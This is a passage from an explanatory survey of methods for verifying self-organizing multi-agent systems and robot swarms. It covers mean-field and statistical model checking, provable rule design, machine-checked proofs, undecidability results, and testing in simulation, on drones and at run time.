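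The equation assumes that any agent can meet any other. When position limits who can meet, the equation has a different kind of error, which does not disappear as the group grows. If agents stand in a row and can activate only their neighbours, the active ones form clusters. Those in the middle of a cluster have nobody to activate, so activity spreads more slowly than the equation predicts. Lerman and colleagues found a mild form of this problem in foraging robots that crowded together near the home area, so the researchers assigned a higher encounter rate to robots on their way home than to searching robots. They warn that there may be no formula for the rates if, for example, all the objects to collect are in the middle of the arena.

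Mean-field model checking uses the equation to answer questions about one agent in a large group. In the limit, a single agent still behaves randomly, but the others affect it only through their average. Bortolussi and Hillston therefore solve the equation first, then build a small Markov chain for one agent, with transition rates that follow the solution over time.

Suppose half the agents in the example are active at the start, so that x stays at one half. An idle agent then becomes active at rate 2 × 1/2 = 1, and the probability that it does so within two time units is 1 − e⁻², or about 86%. This calculation needs only a two-state chain, regardless of the number of agents in the group.

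Bortolussi and Hillston tested the idea on clients that send requests to servers. Even with a total of only 15 clients and servers, the four-state chain for a single client gave probabilities close to those from simulation. Bortolussi and Hillston call the mathematical bounds on the error very loose, so a designer has to rely on comparisons with simulation. Their method covers properties with a time limit because the limit theorem does too. *Design and Optimisation of the FlyFast Front-end for Attribute-based Coordination* (Latella and Massink, 2017) describes FlyFast, a tool that does the same for systems in which all agents act in step.

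### How many simulation runs are enough?

Statistical model checking estimates the probability that a property holds by simulating the system many times and taking the share of runs that satisfy the property. It needs only a simulator that produces independent runs, so the model can keep the agents' positions, identities and complicated rules.

Suppose the true probability is p and the estimate from N runs is p̂. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, states that the two differ by ε or more with a probability of at most 2e^(−2Nε²). To keep this below δ, it is enough to choose

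N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For a margin of one percentage point, ε = 0.01, and 95% confidence, δ = 0.05, this is 3.689 / 0.0002, or 18,445 runs. Other values show what makes sampling expensive:

| Margin ε | Confidence | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 738 |
| 0.01 | 95% | 18,445 |
| 0.01 | 99.9% | 38,005 |
| 0.001 | 95% | 1,844,440 |

Raising the confidence level requires few extra runs, but each additional decimal place of precision multiplies the number of runs by 100. The formula does not include the number of global states, so the required number of runs is the same for two robots as for two thousand, although each run takes longer with more robots.

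The formula is conservative because it must hold for every probability p. Outcomes vary most when p is near one half, so fewer runs are enough when p is close to 0 or 1. Gainer and colleagues used 500 runs per estimate for their flying vehicles and reported an average margin of two percentage points at 99% confidence. For the same number of runs and confidence level, the formula guarantees a margin of only about seven points. For swarms of more than seven vehicles, sampling was their only option, and they used 4,000 runs to compare individual positions.

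Often a designer sees no failures. If each run fails with probability p, the chance that N runs all succeed is (1 − p)ᴺ, which is roughly e^(−pN). This drops to 5% when pN = ln 20, or about 3. So after N runs without a failure, the designer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/N. For 18,445 successful runs, that is about one in 6,100.

Even 18,445 runs may not be enough to catch a rare failure. The copying pair still disagrees after ten rounds once in 59,049 trials, so 18,445 runs have a 73% chance of missing this failure. To show that a failure rate is below one in a million, a designer needs about three million runs without a failure, which takes 35 days at one run per second. Measuring a rate of one in a million to within 10% takes about 384 million runs, or 12 years at the same speed. Running simulations in parallel reduces this time. Importance sampling, which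 makes failures artificially common and then corrects for this, can reduce the number of runs, but it works well only if the designer has some idea of how the failures happen.

Properties without a time limit are also difficult to check by sampling, because every simulation has to stop. In the group of 100 idle and active agents, activity is certain to die out eventually, but it would almost never do so within a simulation of 1,000 time units. Sampling would therefore give an estimated probability near 0 when the true value is 1, and running more simulations of the same length would not correct the estimate.

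Sampling also requires a probability for every choice. A check of a Markov decision process can leave some choices without probabilities and find the worst case over all schedulers, the possible ways of making those choices, but a simulator cannot.

### Sampling complicated models

Sampling can treat a simulator as a black box, so researchers have applied it to models that cannot be checked exhaustively. *Statistical Model Checking of the Island Model* (Blando, Fagiolo and colleagues, 2026) studies an economic model in which 20 agents move around a grid of islands that represent technologies. Miners produce goods on a known island, explorers search at random for new ones, and imitators move to more productive islands that they have heard about. The simulator only had to restart with a new random seed, advance by one step, and report a quantity such as total output.

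The statistical model checker MultiVeStA added runs in batches of 30 until the 95% confidence interval for the average logarithm of output was no wider than 1. When Blando and colleagues varied how much workers gain from sharing an island, 60 runs were always enough. This is far fewer than 18,445, partly because the required precision was low. With natural logarithms, an interval of width 1 covers a factor of about 2.7 in output.

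If exploration stopped after step 50, the average logarithm of output levelled off at about 10.4. If miners kept a 0.1 probability per step of leaving their islands to explore, the average reached about 22.7 by step 201. Growth was highest at this probability, because when too many agents explore, too few remain to produce anything.

Blando and colleagues also compared settings in pairs and found a statistically significant difference in final output in six of seven cases. When they varied the weight that past skills have in new discoveries, the results reached the required precision only at 0 and 0.1. The runs varied too much at higher values, and the model's default is 0.5.

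These results concern averages. In this model, early luck can lock an economy into a poor technology, so the average may describe few individual runs. To find out how often a group gets stuck, a designer would need a different query that asks for the share of runs ending below some threshold.

Other work from 2026 uses MultiVeStA in the same way. *Statistical Model Checking of the Keynes+Schumpeter Model* (2026) applies it to a model of a whole economy. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) applies it to Schelling's segregation model and compares the original with a version in which one agent leaves part of its decision to a language model. Nobody can write out such an agent's transition probabilities for a model like the ones above, but a simulator can run the agent.

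### When the probabilities are uncertain

The probabilities in a model usually come from measurements or guesses, and small errors in them can compound. A robot that completes each step with probability 0.99 gets through 100 steps without a mistake 37% of the time. If the true probability is 0.98, it does so only 13% of the time. More simulation runs using 0.99 would not reveal the error.

In *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems*, Berthon, Katoen and colleagues (2026) therefore ask whether a coalition can achieve its goal with a required probability even if every transition probability in the model may be wrong by up to ε. In their example, two companies on a river can each treat their wastewater or discharge it untreated. If the water quality is normal and only one company treats its wastewater, the quality has a 50% chance of becoming high and a 50% chance of becoming low.

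In this model, one company alone can ensure high quality at the next step with a probability of at least 0.5. If the probabilities may be off by 0.05, the true value could be 0.45, so the 0.5 guarantee would fail. The two companies together can still guarantee high quality with a probability of at least 0.95.

Errors in the probabilities may also have a common cause, and knowing this can give a stronger guarantee. In a second version of the river example, one unknown quantity x, between 0 and 0.25, affects two probabilities. When only one company treats its wastewater, the water quality rises from normal to high with probability 0.5 + x and then stays high with probability 0.75 − x. The chance that both happen is (0.5 + x)(0.75 − x), which is never below 0.375. If the two errors were independent, the designer would have to combine the lowest value of each probability, 0.5 and 0.5, and could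 guarantee only 0.25.

Berthon and colleagues limit the agents' memory to keep the problem decidable. If errors are independent and at most ε, the problem is in Σ₂ᴾ, a complexity class one level above NP. It is also in Σ₂ᴾ when errors are linked, provided the number of unknown quantities is fixed. If that number can grow, the check involves formulas over the real numbers and may be considerably harder. These bounds assume that the input lists every global state, so state explosion remains a problem.

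When not even a range for the errors is known, sampling can help. In *Verification of Complex Adaptive Systems*, Bortolussi, Cabri and colleagues describe a method that treats the probability of success as a function of the unknown quantities. Calculating this function everywhere is infeasible even for simple models, so the method simulates the system at selected values and uses machine learning to estimate the rest. They warn that even this can take too long for large systems, and that it becomes harder still if the unknown quantities change over time, as demand at a bike-sharing station does during the day.

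## Can rules be designed so that the outcome is provable?

Di Stefano and Lang checked a leader election in which seven nodes had to agree on node 0 as leader, although a newer value could replace a better one. A model checker took several minutes to prove that they always agree. With a small change to the rule, this can be proved without a model checker.

Suppose a node accepts a neighbour's value only if it is smaller than its own. All seven values start at 7, so they add up to 49. Every change lowers the sum by at least 1, so there can be at most 49 changes. Once the changes stop, node 0 must hold 0. Its neighbours must hold 0 too, because otherwise they would have accepted its value, and so on through the network. The argument works for any number of connected nodes if messages keep arriving.

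The new rule has this short proof but is less flexible than the original. The timestamps in the original design allow a new election if node 0 breaks down, whereas values under the new rule can never rise again. Other ways of designing provable rules involve similar trade-offs.

### Patterns built from local views

Coppola, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Provable self-organizing pattern formation by a swarm of robots with limited knowledge*, derive the rule from the pattern that the robots should form. Their robots cannot communicate, remember anything or tell one another apart. On a grid without edges, each robot senses which of the eight surrounding cells are occupied, and it knows which way is north. It can therefore be in 2⁸ = 256 local states. With eight directions of movement, there are 2,048 combinations of a state and a move, which the procedure reduces in three steps:

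1. Delete every move into an occupied cell.
2. Delete every move after which the robot and its former neighbours might no longer form a connected group.
3. Delete every move from a local state that occurs in the target pattern.

When a robot acts, it picks one of the remaining moves at random, or stays where it is if none remain. For example, four robots can form a triangle with three in a row and one above the middle:

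| Position in the triangle | Where the robot senses neighbours |
|---|---|
| Left | east, northeast |
| Middle | west, north, east |
| Right | west, northwest |
| Top | southwest, south, southeast |

A robot in one of these four states never moves, because it cannot sense whether the rest of the swarm is still in disorder. A robot whose only neighbour is to the east may move north, northeast, south or southeast. Moving east would cause a collision, and the other three moves would leave the neighbour behind.

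As long as only one robot moves at a time, the first two deletions prevent collisions and keep the swarm connected. But the swarm could still reach a deadlock, where it is in a wrong pattern and no robot can move, or a livelock, where it cycles endlessly through wrong patterns.

To rule out livelocks, Coppola and colleagues check a graph of the 256 local states instead of the global state space. Arrows between the states show how a robot's surroundings can change when it moves, a neighbour moves or a new neighbour arrives. The graph stays the same size however many robots there are, whereas the number of connected patterns the robots can form grows from 110 for four robots to about 940,000 for nine.

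The proof requires four conditions:

- From any local state, a robot can reach every local state in the target pattern through its own moves and those of its neighbours.
- Unless the target is complete, the swarm always reaches a pattern in which some robot is free to travel. This means that the robot can move and that its neighbours form a single connected group, so it isn't holding two parts of the swarm together. Two tests on local states are enough to establish this condition.
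- A free robot can reach every open position around its neighbours.
- If a free robot arrives next to one that cannot move, the stationary robot becomes able to move, unless others surround it.

If these conditions hold and there are no deadlocks, the swarm can reach the target from every connected starting pattern. Because the robots choose their moves at random, they then reach it with probability 1, but the theorem does not bound how long this takes. The last step of the proof moves rather informally from a robot that can reach every open position to a swarm that can reach every pattern.

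Ruling out deadlocks requires a search for other patterns in which no robot can move, which can be done by hand for the triangle. Coppola and colleagues show that in patterns of this kind, every robot in a deadlock must be in one of the target's local states. Suppose one robot is in the "left" state. The robot to its east has a neighbour to the west but none to the northwest, so it must be in the "middle" state. The next robot to the east has no neighbour to the north, so it must be in the "right" state. These three robots and the one on top form the triangle. Starting from any of the other three states gives the same result, so no deadlock exists. For larger patterns, the number of combinations to search grows with the number of robots, so this part of the method is still subject to state explosion.

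Coppola and colleagues simulated six patterns on the grid: triangles of 4 and 9 robots, a hexagon of 6, a T of 12, a cross of 20 and a line of 50. The robots formed all six without collisions or separations, but the cross took at least 250,000 moves. The line had failed the check because a robot at the end of a line has only one neighbour, which the conditions never allow in a target pattern. The line still formed, so failing the check does not show that a rule is wrong.

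Removing further moves from the rule made the triangles form orders of magnitude faster, but the changed rule no longer met the third condition. For the hexagon, it also violated the first condition, and the hexagon never formed. Coppola and colleagues then used this faster rule for triangles in continuous space, so the livelock proof does not cover those experiments. In realistic simulations of flying robots, four robots completed the triangle within 500 seconds in 48 of 50 runs, and nine did so within 5,000 seconds in 20 of 50. No robots collided or separated. In a simpler simulation of nine robots as moving points, the swarm separated in one of 50 runs, after two robots that could not sense each other started moving at almost the same time.

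The method also assumes that exactly the right number of robots take part and that all of them work. If one of the nine breaks down, the other eight cannot form the target.

### Starting from the required property

*Property-driven design for swarm robotics* (Brambilla, Pinciroli and colleagues, 2012) describes a method in which the designer first writes down the required properties, then improves a probabilistic model until it satisfies them. The designer then moves to simulation and finally to real robots. If the results at one stage contradict the model, the designer corrects the model and checks it again.

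One example is a swarm designed to gather on one of two black spots in an arena. All the robots had to be on the same spot within 1,000 seconds, and the group, once complete, had to stay together for at least ten seconds with a probability of at least 0.67.

In the model, a robot wanders until it enters a black spot, stops there, and then leaves with some probability at each step. The model counts the robots in each area and ignores their paths. It sets the chance of entering a spot equal to the spot's share of the arena's area, as if a robot could jump anywhere.

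With a fixed probability of leaving, the swarm performed poorly even at the best value that PRISM could find. Brambilla and colleagues therefore changed the rule so that a robot is likely to leave if it senses few others and unlikely to leave if it senses many. Their printed formula has the opposite effect, so an implementation should follow the description in words. The table shows how often all the robots gathered in time:

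| Robots | Model, fixed probability of leaving | Model, improved rule | Simulation, improved rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 100 of 100 runs |
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.79 | 53 of 100 runs |
| 50 | 0.00009 | 0.25 | 2 of 100 runs |

The improved rule also satisfied the requirement about staying together, which the original rule had failed for every group size.

The model's predictions were too optimistic for 20 and 50 robots. Brambilla and colleagues attribute this to robots getting in one another's way, which the model leaves out. For 20 robots, another reason may be that the model used a 0.0625 chance of entering a spot, while the printed areas give 0.04.

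They lowered this chance until the model predicted success rates of 0.53 and 0.01, close to the simulated rates. Because they chose the new values to fit those runs, the agreement is no evidence that the model would be accurate for a different arena.

In the last stage, ten real robots gathered in time and stayed together in all ten runs. With so few runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

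Property-driven design can reveal that a rule will not work for large groups before anyone builds a robot. But the proof applies only to the model. The designer still has to turn the model into a program for each robot, and Brambilla and colleagues acknowledge that this step depends on the designer's skill.

### Refining a description step by step

Refinement develops a model into a program through a series of proved steps. The designer starts with a simple description, adds details in stages, and proves at each stage that the new version does nothing the previous one ruled out.

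In the leader election example, the most abstract version has a single event in which all nodes adopt 0 at once. The next version replaces it with many small events, where one node at a time accepts a smaller value. The small event that completes the agreement corresponds to the abstract event, and the earlier ones are preparation. The designer must prove that this final event has the same effect as the abstract one, and that the preparation cannot go on forever. The second point follows from the fact that each small event lowers the sum of the values.

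*Formal Development of Self-organising Systems* (Smith and Sanders, 2009) uses this top-down approach for agents that arrange themselves into a given configuration. *Formal development of multi-agent systems using MAZE* (2016) applies refinement to an algorithm for robots that assemble themselves into shapes.

*A Stepwise Refinement based Development of Self-Organizing Multi-Agent Systems* (Graja, Migeon and colleagues, 2016) uses refinement in Event-B, a language that describes a system as variables and events that change them. It models a colony of foraging ants, as *Formal Modelling and Verification of Cooperative Ant Behaviour in Event-B* (Laibinis, Troubitsyna and colleagues, 2014) had done. Graja and colleagues first develop the behaviour of a single ant and then prove what the colony achieves, whereas most work in Event-B starts from the global goal. They chose this order because they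 consider it closer to how people design self-organizing systems.

The initial model contains only a cycle in which each ant perceives, decides and acts. Three refinements add the possible actions, the decisions that lead to them and the perceptions behind the decisions. The software generates a list of statements to prove at each stage and proves many of them itself:

| Refinement | Statements to prove | Proved automatically |
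|---|---|---|
| Actions | 35 | 85% |
| Decisions | 62 | 79% |
| Perceptions | 59 | 40% |

A failed proof can show what is missing from a rule. In the first refinement, Graja and colleagues could not prove that ants never enter a cell with an obstacle, because the event for moving allowed it. They added a condition to prevent this, but an ant that had chosen a blocked cell would then have been stuck, so they added another event that sends such an ant back to perceiving.

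To prove that the ants bring all the food to the nest, Graja and colleagues assign each kind of action a quantity that it reduces:

| Action | Quantity that falls |
|---|---|
| Picking up food | food remaining outside the nest |
| Returning to the nest | total distance between returning ants and the nest |
| Following the smell of food | total distance between these ants and the food |
| Wandering at random | number of ants that are wandering at random |

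The last line needs an extra assumption, because an ant could wander forever without smelling anything. Graja and colleagues assume strong fairness, meaning that an event that is possible again and again must eventually happen. This is plausible for random movement in a limited area, but it takes for granted much of what is difficult about foraging. The proof also requires that no food or obstacles appear while the ants work.

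A separate proof shows that the ants will eventually detect food that appears later, provided an exploring ant has already chosen the food's location as its next step. The model counts food as detected when an ant makes that choice, so the proof gives little evidence about whether the colony will find new food.

### Machine-checked proofs about swarms

A single proof in a proof assistant can cover any number of robots because the number remains a symbol, n, throughout. The proof is about an arbitrary robot or pair of robots and never lists the global states. Positions can also be points in continuous space.

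*Computer Aided Formal Design of Swarm Robotics Algorithms* (Balabonski, Courtieu and colleagues, 2021) uses the proof assistant Coq to design a rule for search and rescue. A flying robot, the companion, follows a rescue team away from a base. Other robots must form a chain of radio relays between the base and the companion. The chain must never break, and no two robots may collide.

They wrote the rule and the proof together, adding abilities to the robots whenever they found a problem:

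- A relay that senses only its two neighbours cannot tell which one is nearer the companion. The robots therefore carry numbers in the order of their launch, and each follows a robot with a lower number.
- When the companion returns towards the base, the relays become crowded and some have to withdraw. A robot that was following one of them could then lose contact. Each robot therefore has a light that warns the others not to follow it because it may soon withdraw.

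Suppose a robot can travel at most a distance D in one round. Before moving, it checks that its destination is more than 2D from every lower-numbered robot it senses, and if not, it stays where it is. If a lower-numbered robot comes within D of it, it withdraws.

With these margins, the proof that robots never collide is short. Take two robots, A and B, where B has the higher number. If B moves, its destination is more than 2D from A's old position. A travels at most D, so the two end up more than D apart. B withdraws whenever A is within D, so if B stays, A is too far away to reach it.

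Proving that the chain never breaks is harder. Each robot must be able to sense others more than 7D away, so that new relays can join in time. The complete proof is about 10,500 lines long, and the specification is 540. The proof covers every rule that meets certain conditions on how a robot chooses whom to follow, where to go and whether to move. Balabonski and colleagues also give one concrete rule, but they checked by hand that it meets these conditions.

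The proof covers any number of robots in continuous space, but it assumes that all robots act simultaneously, that none fails, that their sensors are exact and that the base never runs out of relays. Balabonski and colleagues leave to future work whether real devices meet these conditions.

The HOL Light proof about ants by Maggesi and Perini Brogi also holds for colonies of any size, but only in a world with five locations. It shows that if the short route has more scent than either point on the long one, and still does after the next step, all the ants are on the short route one step later. It does not prove that the short route will get more scent in the first place. Maggesi and Perini Brogi also calculated all 13 situations that two ants can reach in 30 steps from a start without scent. In one of them, a point on the long route has the most scent.

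Proof assistants can also show that no rule works, which a model checker cannot do by testing one rule at a time. *Impossibility of Gathering, a Certification* (2014) presents a Coq proof of a classic result by Suzuki and Yamashita that no deterministic rule guarantees two robots will meet if they start at different points and both follow it.

The usual argument assumes that the robots have no memory and that each has its own coordinate system, in which the other can always appear one unit away. Every situation therefore looks the same to each robot, and the rule always prescribes the same move. If this move leads to the midpoint, the scheduler activates the robots alternately, and each activation only halves the distance between them. If it leads anywhere else, the scheduler activates both together, and their mirror-image moves take them to different points. *Impossibility of Gathering,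 a Certification* extends the result to any even number of robots when several may start at the same point, because half of them can start at each of two points and each half then behaves like a single robot.

The main drawback of a proof assistant is the work of finding the argument and writing it in enough detail for the program to check. AI systems can now do much of this work. The proof assistant checks their proofs just as it checks those written by people, so nobody has to trust the AI system. As with the formula for a model checker, people still have to make sure the definitions and the theorem describe the system they want to build.

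### Why no procedure finds the rules for every goal

Ideally, a designer would specify a global property and an algorithm would produce a local rule for each agent. Pnueli and Rosner proved in 1990 that no algorithm can do this for every property, even with only two agents. For some arrangements of agents, no algorithm can decide whether suitable rules exist.

The difficulty arises when neither agent knows what the other has observed. Suppose two agents cannot communicate, and the environment sends each a start signal at a time of its choosing. After its signal, an agent must print a series of snapshots of a Turing machine, each showing the tape and the position of the head. The global property has four parts:

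1. Each agent's first snapshot shows the machine's starting position.
2. If both agents start together, they print the same snapshots.
3. If one agent starts exactly one snapshot ahead, each snapshot it prints must be the machine's next step after the one that the other is printing at the same time.
4. Each agent eventually prints a snapshot in which the machine has halted.

Neither agent knows when the other started, so each agent's output must be right for every possible start time of the other. If agent 1 starts one snapshot ahead, it prints its second snapshot while agent 2 prints the starting position. Agent 1's second snapshot must therefore show the machine's true second position. Agent 2's second snapshot must show it too, because the agents might have started together. The same reasoning applies to every later snapshot, so both agents must print the machine's real computation. They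 can satisfy the fourth part only if the machine halts, and no algorithm can decide for every machine whether it halts.

Finding a useful social law is only NP-complete because there are finitely many laws to consider. Pnueli and Rosner's agents may have any finite amount of memory, so there is no limit on the size of the rules a search might have to check. If a designer limits both the memory and the number of agents, the search becomes finite, though it may still take far too long.

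Balabonski and colleagues describe earlier programs that automatically found rules for robots to explore a ring of locations or gather on it, but only for a few robots. They doubt that this approach can extend to any number of robots, because even checking a given rule on a ring is undecidable when the number of robots is not fixed.

The procedure of Coppola and colleagues avoids the problem by constructing exactly one candidate rule for every pattern. If that rule fails the check, the designer has to change the pattern or give the robots better sensors, memory or a way to communicate.

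## Why do designers still test by simulating and building?

Most designers of self-organizing systems write a local rule, run it in a simulator, change it and run it again, without ever attempting a proof. Inverso and colleagues call simulation the most widely used way to study collective behaviour and find that formal analysis has hardly gone beyond simple examples. *Towards formal models and languages for verifiable Multi-Robot Systems* (De Nicola, Di Stefano and Inverso, 2018) reports that designers of multi-robot systems usually judge correctness by simulation or by experiments in a controlled environment.

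Few researchers test under realistic conditions. Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026), in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, surveyed 330 recent papers proposing new methods for robot swarms. Only 8% included an outdoor experiment, and only 1% used more than three drones outdoors.

### What stands in the way of a proof

Simulation takes little extra work because the designer has to write the agents' program anyway. De Nicola and colleagues reviewed Buzz, a programming language for robot swarms. It works with a simulator in which the designer changes the number of robots by editing a configuration file. For an exhaustive check, the designer must also describe the rule and the surroundings in the model checker's language. The check then runs into state explosion, because doubling the number of robots squares the number of global states. If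 each robot interacts with only a few neighbours, the same doubling only roughly doubles the work of simulating one step.

A proof also needs a formula, and for many goals nobody has agreed on one. On an electronic exchange, one requirement is easy to write down: once the exchange has processed all orders, the highest price any buyer offers must be lower than the lowest price any seller accepts. A "stable market" is harder to define because, as Inverso and colleagues point out, stability also depends on how traders respond to the exchange's rules. Other market properties are averages from historical data. For example, an order four times as large moves the price about twice as far on average. No single computation can violate such a pattern, so a designer has to compare many simulated orders with the data.

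Designers may doubt that the model matches the real system even when they have a formula. Two teams modelled the alpha algorithm from the same short description and reached opposite conclusions about two robots taking turns. The survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* lists reasons why a robot's environment is hard to model: sensors have blind spots and interfere with each other, parts wear out, and in a group each robot is part of the others' environment.

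Many people who study collective behaviour are biologists or economists with no training in logic, so writing the specification is their first barrier. General-purpose languages for concurrent programs usually assume that a sender names a receiver, but ants following a scent trail and traders on an exchange don't know whom they are dealing with. Specialised languages can express such interactions more naturally, but each one takes a lot of joint work by computer scientists and experts in the field.

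Finally, the membership of a group may change. Robots leave to recharge or because they break down, and newcomers have to gather information before they can help. A parameterised proof can cover any number of agents that follow a known rule, but not agents whose rule is unknown. For example, an exchange can guarantee its requirement about prices whatever the traders do, because its own software enforces it, but it can't guarantee that the market will stay calm when new traders join with programs that haven't been written yet.

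### The argument for experiment

Edmonds and Bryson (2004), in *The Insufficiency of Formal Design Methods*, argue that designers need experiments as a matter of principle. They start from the theorem that if a specification language can express basic arithmetic, no algorithm can decide for every program and specification whether the program meets it.

For each number n, the proof uses an n-by-n table showing which of the first n programs halt on which of the first n inputs. Each entry is 1 for "halts" or 0 for "never halts", so only finitely many tables are possible for each n (2⁹ = 512 for n = 3). A specification can describe the correct table without anyone knowing its entries. If a checking algorithm existed, one could run it on each possible table until it accepted one, then read off which programs halt. Doing this for every n would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

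Edmonds and Bryson also describe very simple agents that no general method can check. Each agent holds a whole number of units and gains one at every step. It follows one of a fixed set of plans, in which it gives units to particular agents, then tests whether some agent has none left and chooses its next plan based on the result. Groups of these agents can compute anything a Turing machine can.

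These results do not rule out proofs about particular systems. The programs in the proof are finite tables, and the difficulty comes entirely from a specification that refers to the halting of arbitrary programs. A temporal formula about a finite model cannot express that, so checking it always ends. The proof about simple agents depends on stores without an upper limit. If no store can exceed 255, three agents with ten plans each have at most 2,560³ global states, or about 17 billion, so a check is certain to finish.

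The theorem also limits what experiments can show. Running a program and examining its output automatically is itself an algorithm. So if no algorithm can answer a question for every system, no series of automatic tests can either, and watching a group for a million steps doesn't establish what it will do next.

The practical part of the argument is more convincing. A system can meet its specification and still fail its purpose, because people adapt to it. For example, fraud-detection software changes the kinds of fraud people attempt. Designers also don't know all the other systems theirs will interact with. Edmonds and Bryson therefore treat the intended behaviour as a hypothesis that experiments must test. Fromm, in *On Engineering and Emergence*, similarly compares the search for a simple rule behind a complex pattern to the problem of science in general.

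Edmonds and Bryson propose that programmers publish reusable code together with testable hypotheses about its behaviour. Each hypothesis would come with a record of its tests, including the range of settings, the number of runs and the statistical significance. With such a record, anyone planning to use the gathering rule of Brambilla and colleagues for 50 robots would know that it worked far better with ten.

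In 2004, NASA was studying a mission in which 1,000 spacecraft, each weighing about a kilogram, would explore the asteroid belt. They would be out of contact for long periods, so engineers would find it hard to notice and correct errors after launch. In *Verification of NASA Emergent Systems*, Rouff, Vanderbilt and colleagues considered simulation insufficient because harmful behaviour might never appear in a simulated run. But of the formal methods they surveyed, only two had previously been used to analyse the emergent behaviour of swarms. They tried four formal methods on part of the mission and found none sufficient. One was good at finding timing errors between spacecraft but could not evaluate the behaviour of the whole swarm. Another could predict behaviour from probabilities but could not keep track of the mission's goals.

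### Testing the agents and the group

Nascimento, Lucena and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Self-Organizing Multiagent Systems*, test local and global behaviour separately. Their example is a simulated neighbourhood with street lights that communicate by radio. Each light senses brightness and motion, and a neural network controls its lamp and the signals it sends to other lights. The global test requires that everyone finishes their walk and that energy consumption stays below 70%. The local tests cover individual steps, such as whether a light detects brightness after switching on its lamp.

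Every agent publishes a log entry when it acts. For each test, the developer lists the expected entries, and a program turns the list into a state machine that advances when the next expected entry arrives. If an entry doesn't arrive in time, the state machine reports an error at that point.

To try out the method, Nascimento and colleagues inserted a fault that made some lamps go dark. The local test failed between "switch light on" and "detect light". The simulated people cannot walk through complete darkness, so not everyone finished their walk, and the global test failed too. A tester could use the logs to trace this failure to the dark lamps.

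Passing the global tests doesn't show that the local requirements are met, although Nascimento and colleagues write that one can conclude this. For example, a broken lamp in a street that nobody uses doesn't stop anyone from finishing a walk. Faults are especially hard to notice in groups that tolerate the loss of a few members, and they can accumulate until one more makes the group fail. Passing all the local tests doesn't guarantee success either, because two agents that copy each other simultaneously both follow their rule perfectly but never agree.

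A designer can also prove what a single agent does and test the group in simulation. A single robot that follows the alpha algorithm on a small grid has so few states that a model checker can quickly confirm that its program always turns it around when it loses contact. If a simulated swarm of several hundred such robots still breaks apart, the designer knows that the rule is at fault and not its programming.

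Inverso and colleagues mention another combination, in which designers exhaustively check a small group over a short time and then simulate larger groups over longer periods. Checking a small group can reveal faults in how agents interact, which checking one agent cannot. But it misses any fault that needs more agents than the group includes, just as a check of two robots moving at once misses the alpha algorithm's failure with three.

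### From simulation to hardware

Simulation lets a designer create unlikely situations without danger to people or equipment. Even a crude simulator can be useful. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* cites a study by Sotiropoulos and colleagues in which a simple simulation could reproduce all but one of the 33 bugs that occurred during a robot's field test. However, the researchers already knew which bugs to look for, so the study doesn't show that simulation would have revealed them beforehand. It also concerned a single robot, so it provides little evidence about faults that arise between robots.

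Drone experiments by Phillips and colleagues show what a simulator can miss in a group. The team ran the same software package in simulation and on eight identical drones, which ruled out differences between two versions of the program. The simulated radio delivered every message without delay, but outdoors each drone received only about 60% of the messages it should have. In one flight with eight drones, the average delay was between 0.3 and 0.6 seconds, and the longest delay in later flights was almost 2.8 seconds. Two drones had noticeably longer maximum delays than the other six, and the team did not investigate why.

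The hardware exposed a programming error too. Each drone had five milliseconds for its main calculation, which it repeated with increasing precision until the time ran out. The program started another repetition whenever any time was left, even too little to finish it, so the calculation took up to 16 milliseconds. Phillips and colleagues measured how long each repetition took and changed the program to start one only if there was time to finish it. After that, the longest calculation took 5.3 milliseconds.

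### Checking while the system runs

The software in these experiments was itself a form of verification. Run-time verification checks a system during operation, starting from its actual state, so it doesn't have to cover everything that might happen. Every half second, each drone did the following:

1. It calculated a box containing every position it could reach in the next four seconds, allowing for errors in its measured position and speed.
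2. It sent this box to the other drones by radio.
3. It compared its own box with each box it received.
4. If two boxes overlapped, it braked and hovered.

The boxes are deliberately too large, so they can cause false alarms. Dividing the four seconds into shorter steps makes the boxes tighter but takes more calculation.

Phillips and colleagues recorded 140 vehicle flights, including six swarm flights with eight drones. To test the software, they ordered the drones to fly to the same point. The drones detected all 140 forced collisions, on average 3.2 seconds before impact. If the attempts were independent, this result would show with 95% confidence that the software misses at most about 2% of collisions. But drones in the same flight share the same weather and radio conditions, so the evidence is somewhat weaker.

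Lost messages are the main risk. If each message has a 40% chance of getting lost, five in a row all get lost with probability 0.4⁵, or about 1%. Phillips and colleagues therefore want five messages to have a chance of arriving before a collision. The fifth message leaves four periods after the first and then needs time to arrive, so with a four-second horizon,

4 × period + delay ≤ 4 seconds.

The printed formula adds the delay to the four seconds instead of subtracting it, so it would allow longer periods when messages are slower. With a delay of 0.5 seconds, the correct limit is 0.875 seconds, and the chosen period of 0.5 seconds is short enough. With the longest measured delay, the limit drops to about 0.3 seconds, and the chosen period is too long. The 1% figure also assumes that message losses are independent, but radio interference can block several messages in a row.

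The measured calculation times suggest that each drone's computer could compare boxes from almost 4,000 other drones within each period. Phillips and colleagues expect the radio network to fail long before a swarm reaches that size.

Run-time checks suit safety properties because a program can detect that something bad is about to happen and prevent it, but they can't ensure that something good eventually happens. For example, after braking, the drones hovered until a person at the ground station told them to continue.

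A run-time check can also test the assumptions behind an earlier proof. The 2019 survey describes work by Mitsch and colleagues, who proved that a ground robot keeps its distance from moving obstacles, then generated monitors from the same model. The monitors detect when the real world does not match the model and the proof therefore no longer applies.

### Rules that nobody wrote

A genetic algorithm, rather than a programmer, produced the rules for Nascimento and colleagues' street lights. It tried many versions of the neural network and kept those with the best results. Designers can still verify a rule of this kind, but the difficulty depends on what the network takes as input.

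A neural network that reads eight yes/no sensors has only 256 possible inputs. A program can run the network once for each input and write the results in a table. If the network has no memory and always gives the same output for the same input, the table is an ordinary local rule, and a model checker can handle it like any other, however many neurons the network has. But with 30 such sensors, the table would have about a billion rows.

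Measurements such as distances can take infinitely many values, so a table is impossible. But many networks consist of neurons that calculate a weighted sum of their inputs and output it if it is positive, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a robot's network has two such neurons and one input, the distance d to the nearest robot in metres. The neurons calculate

a = max(0, d − 2) and b = max(0, d − 6),

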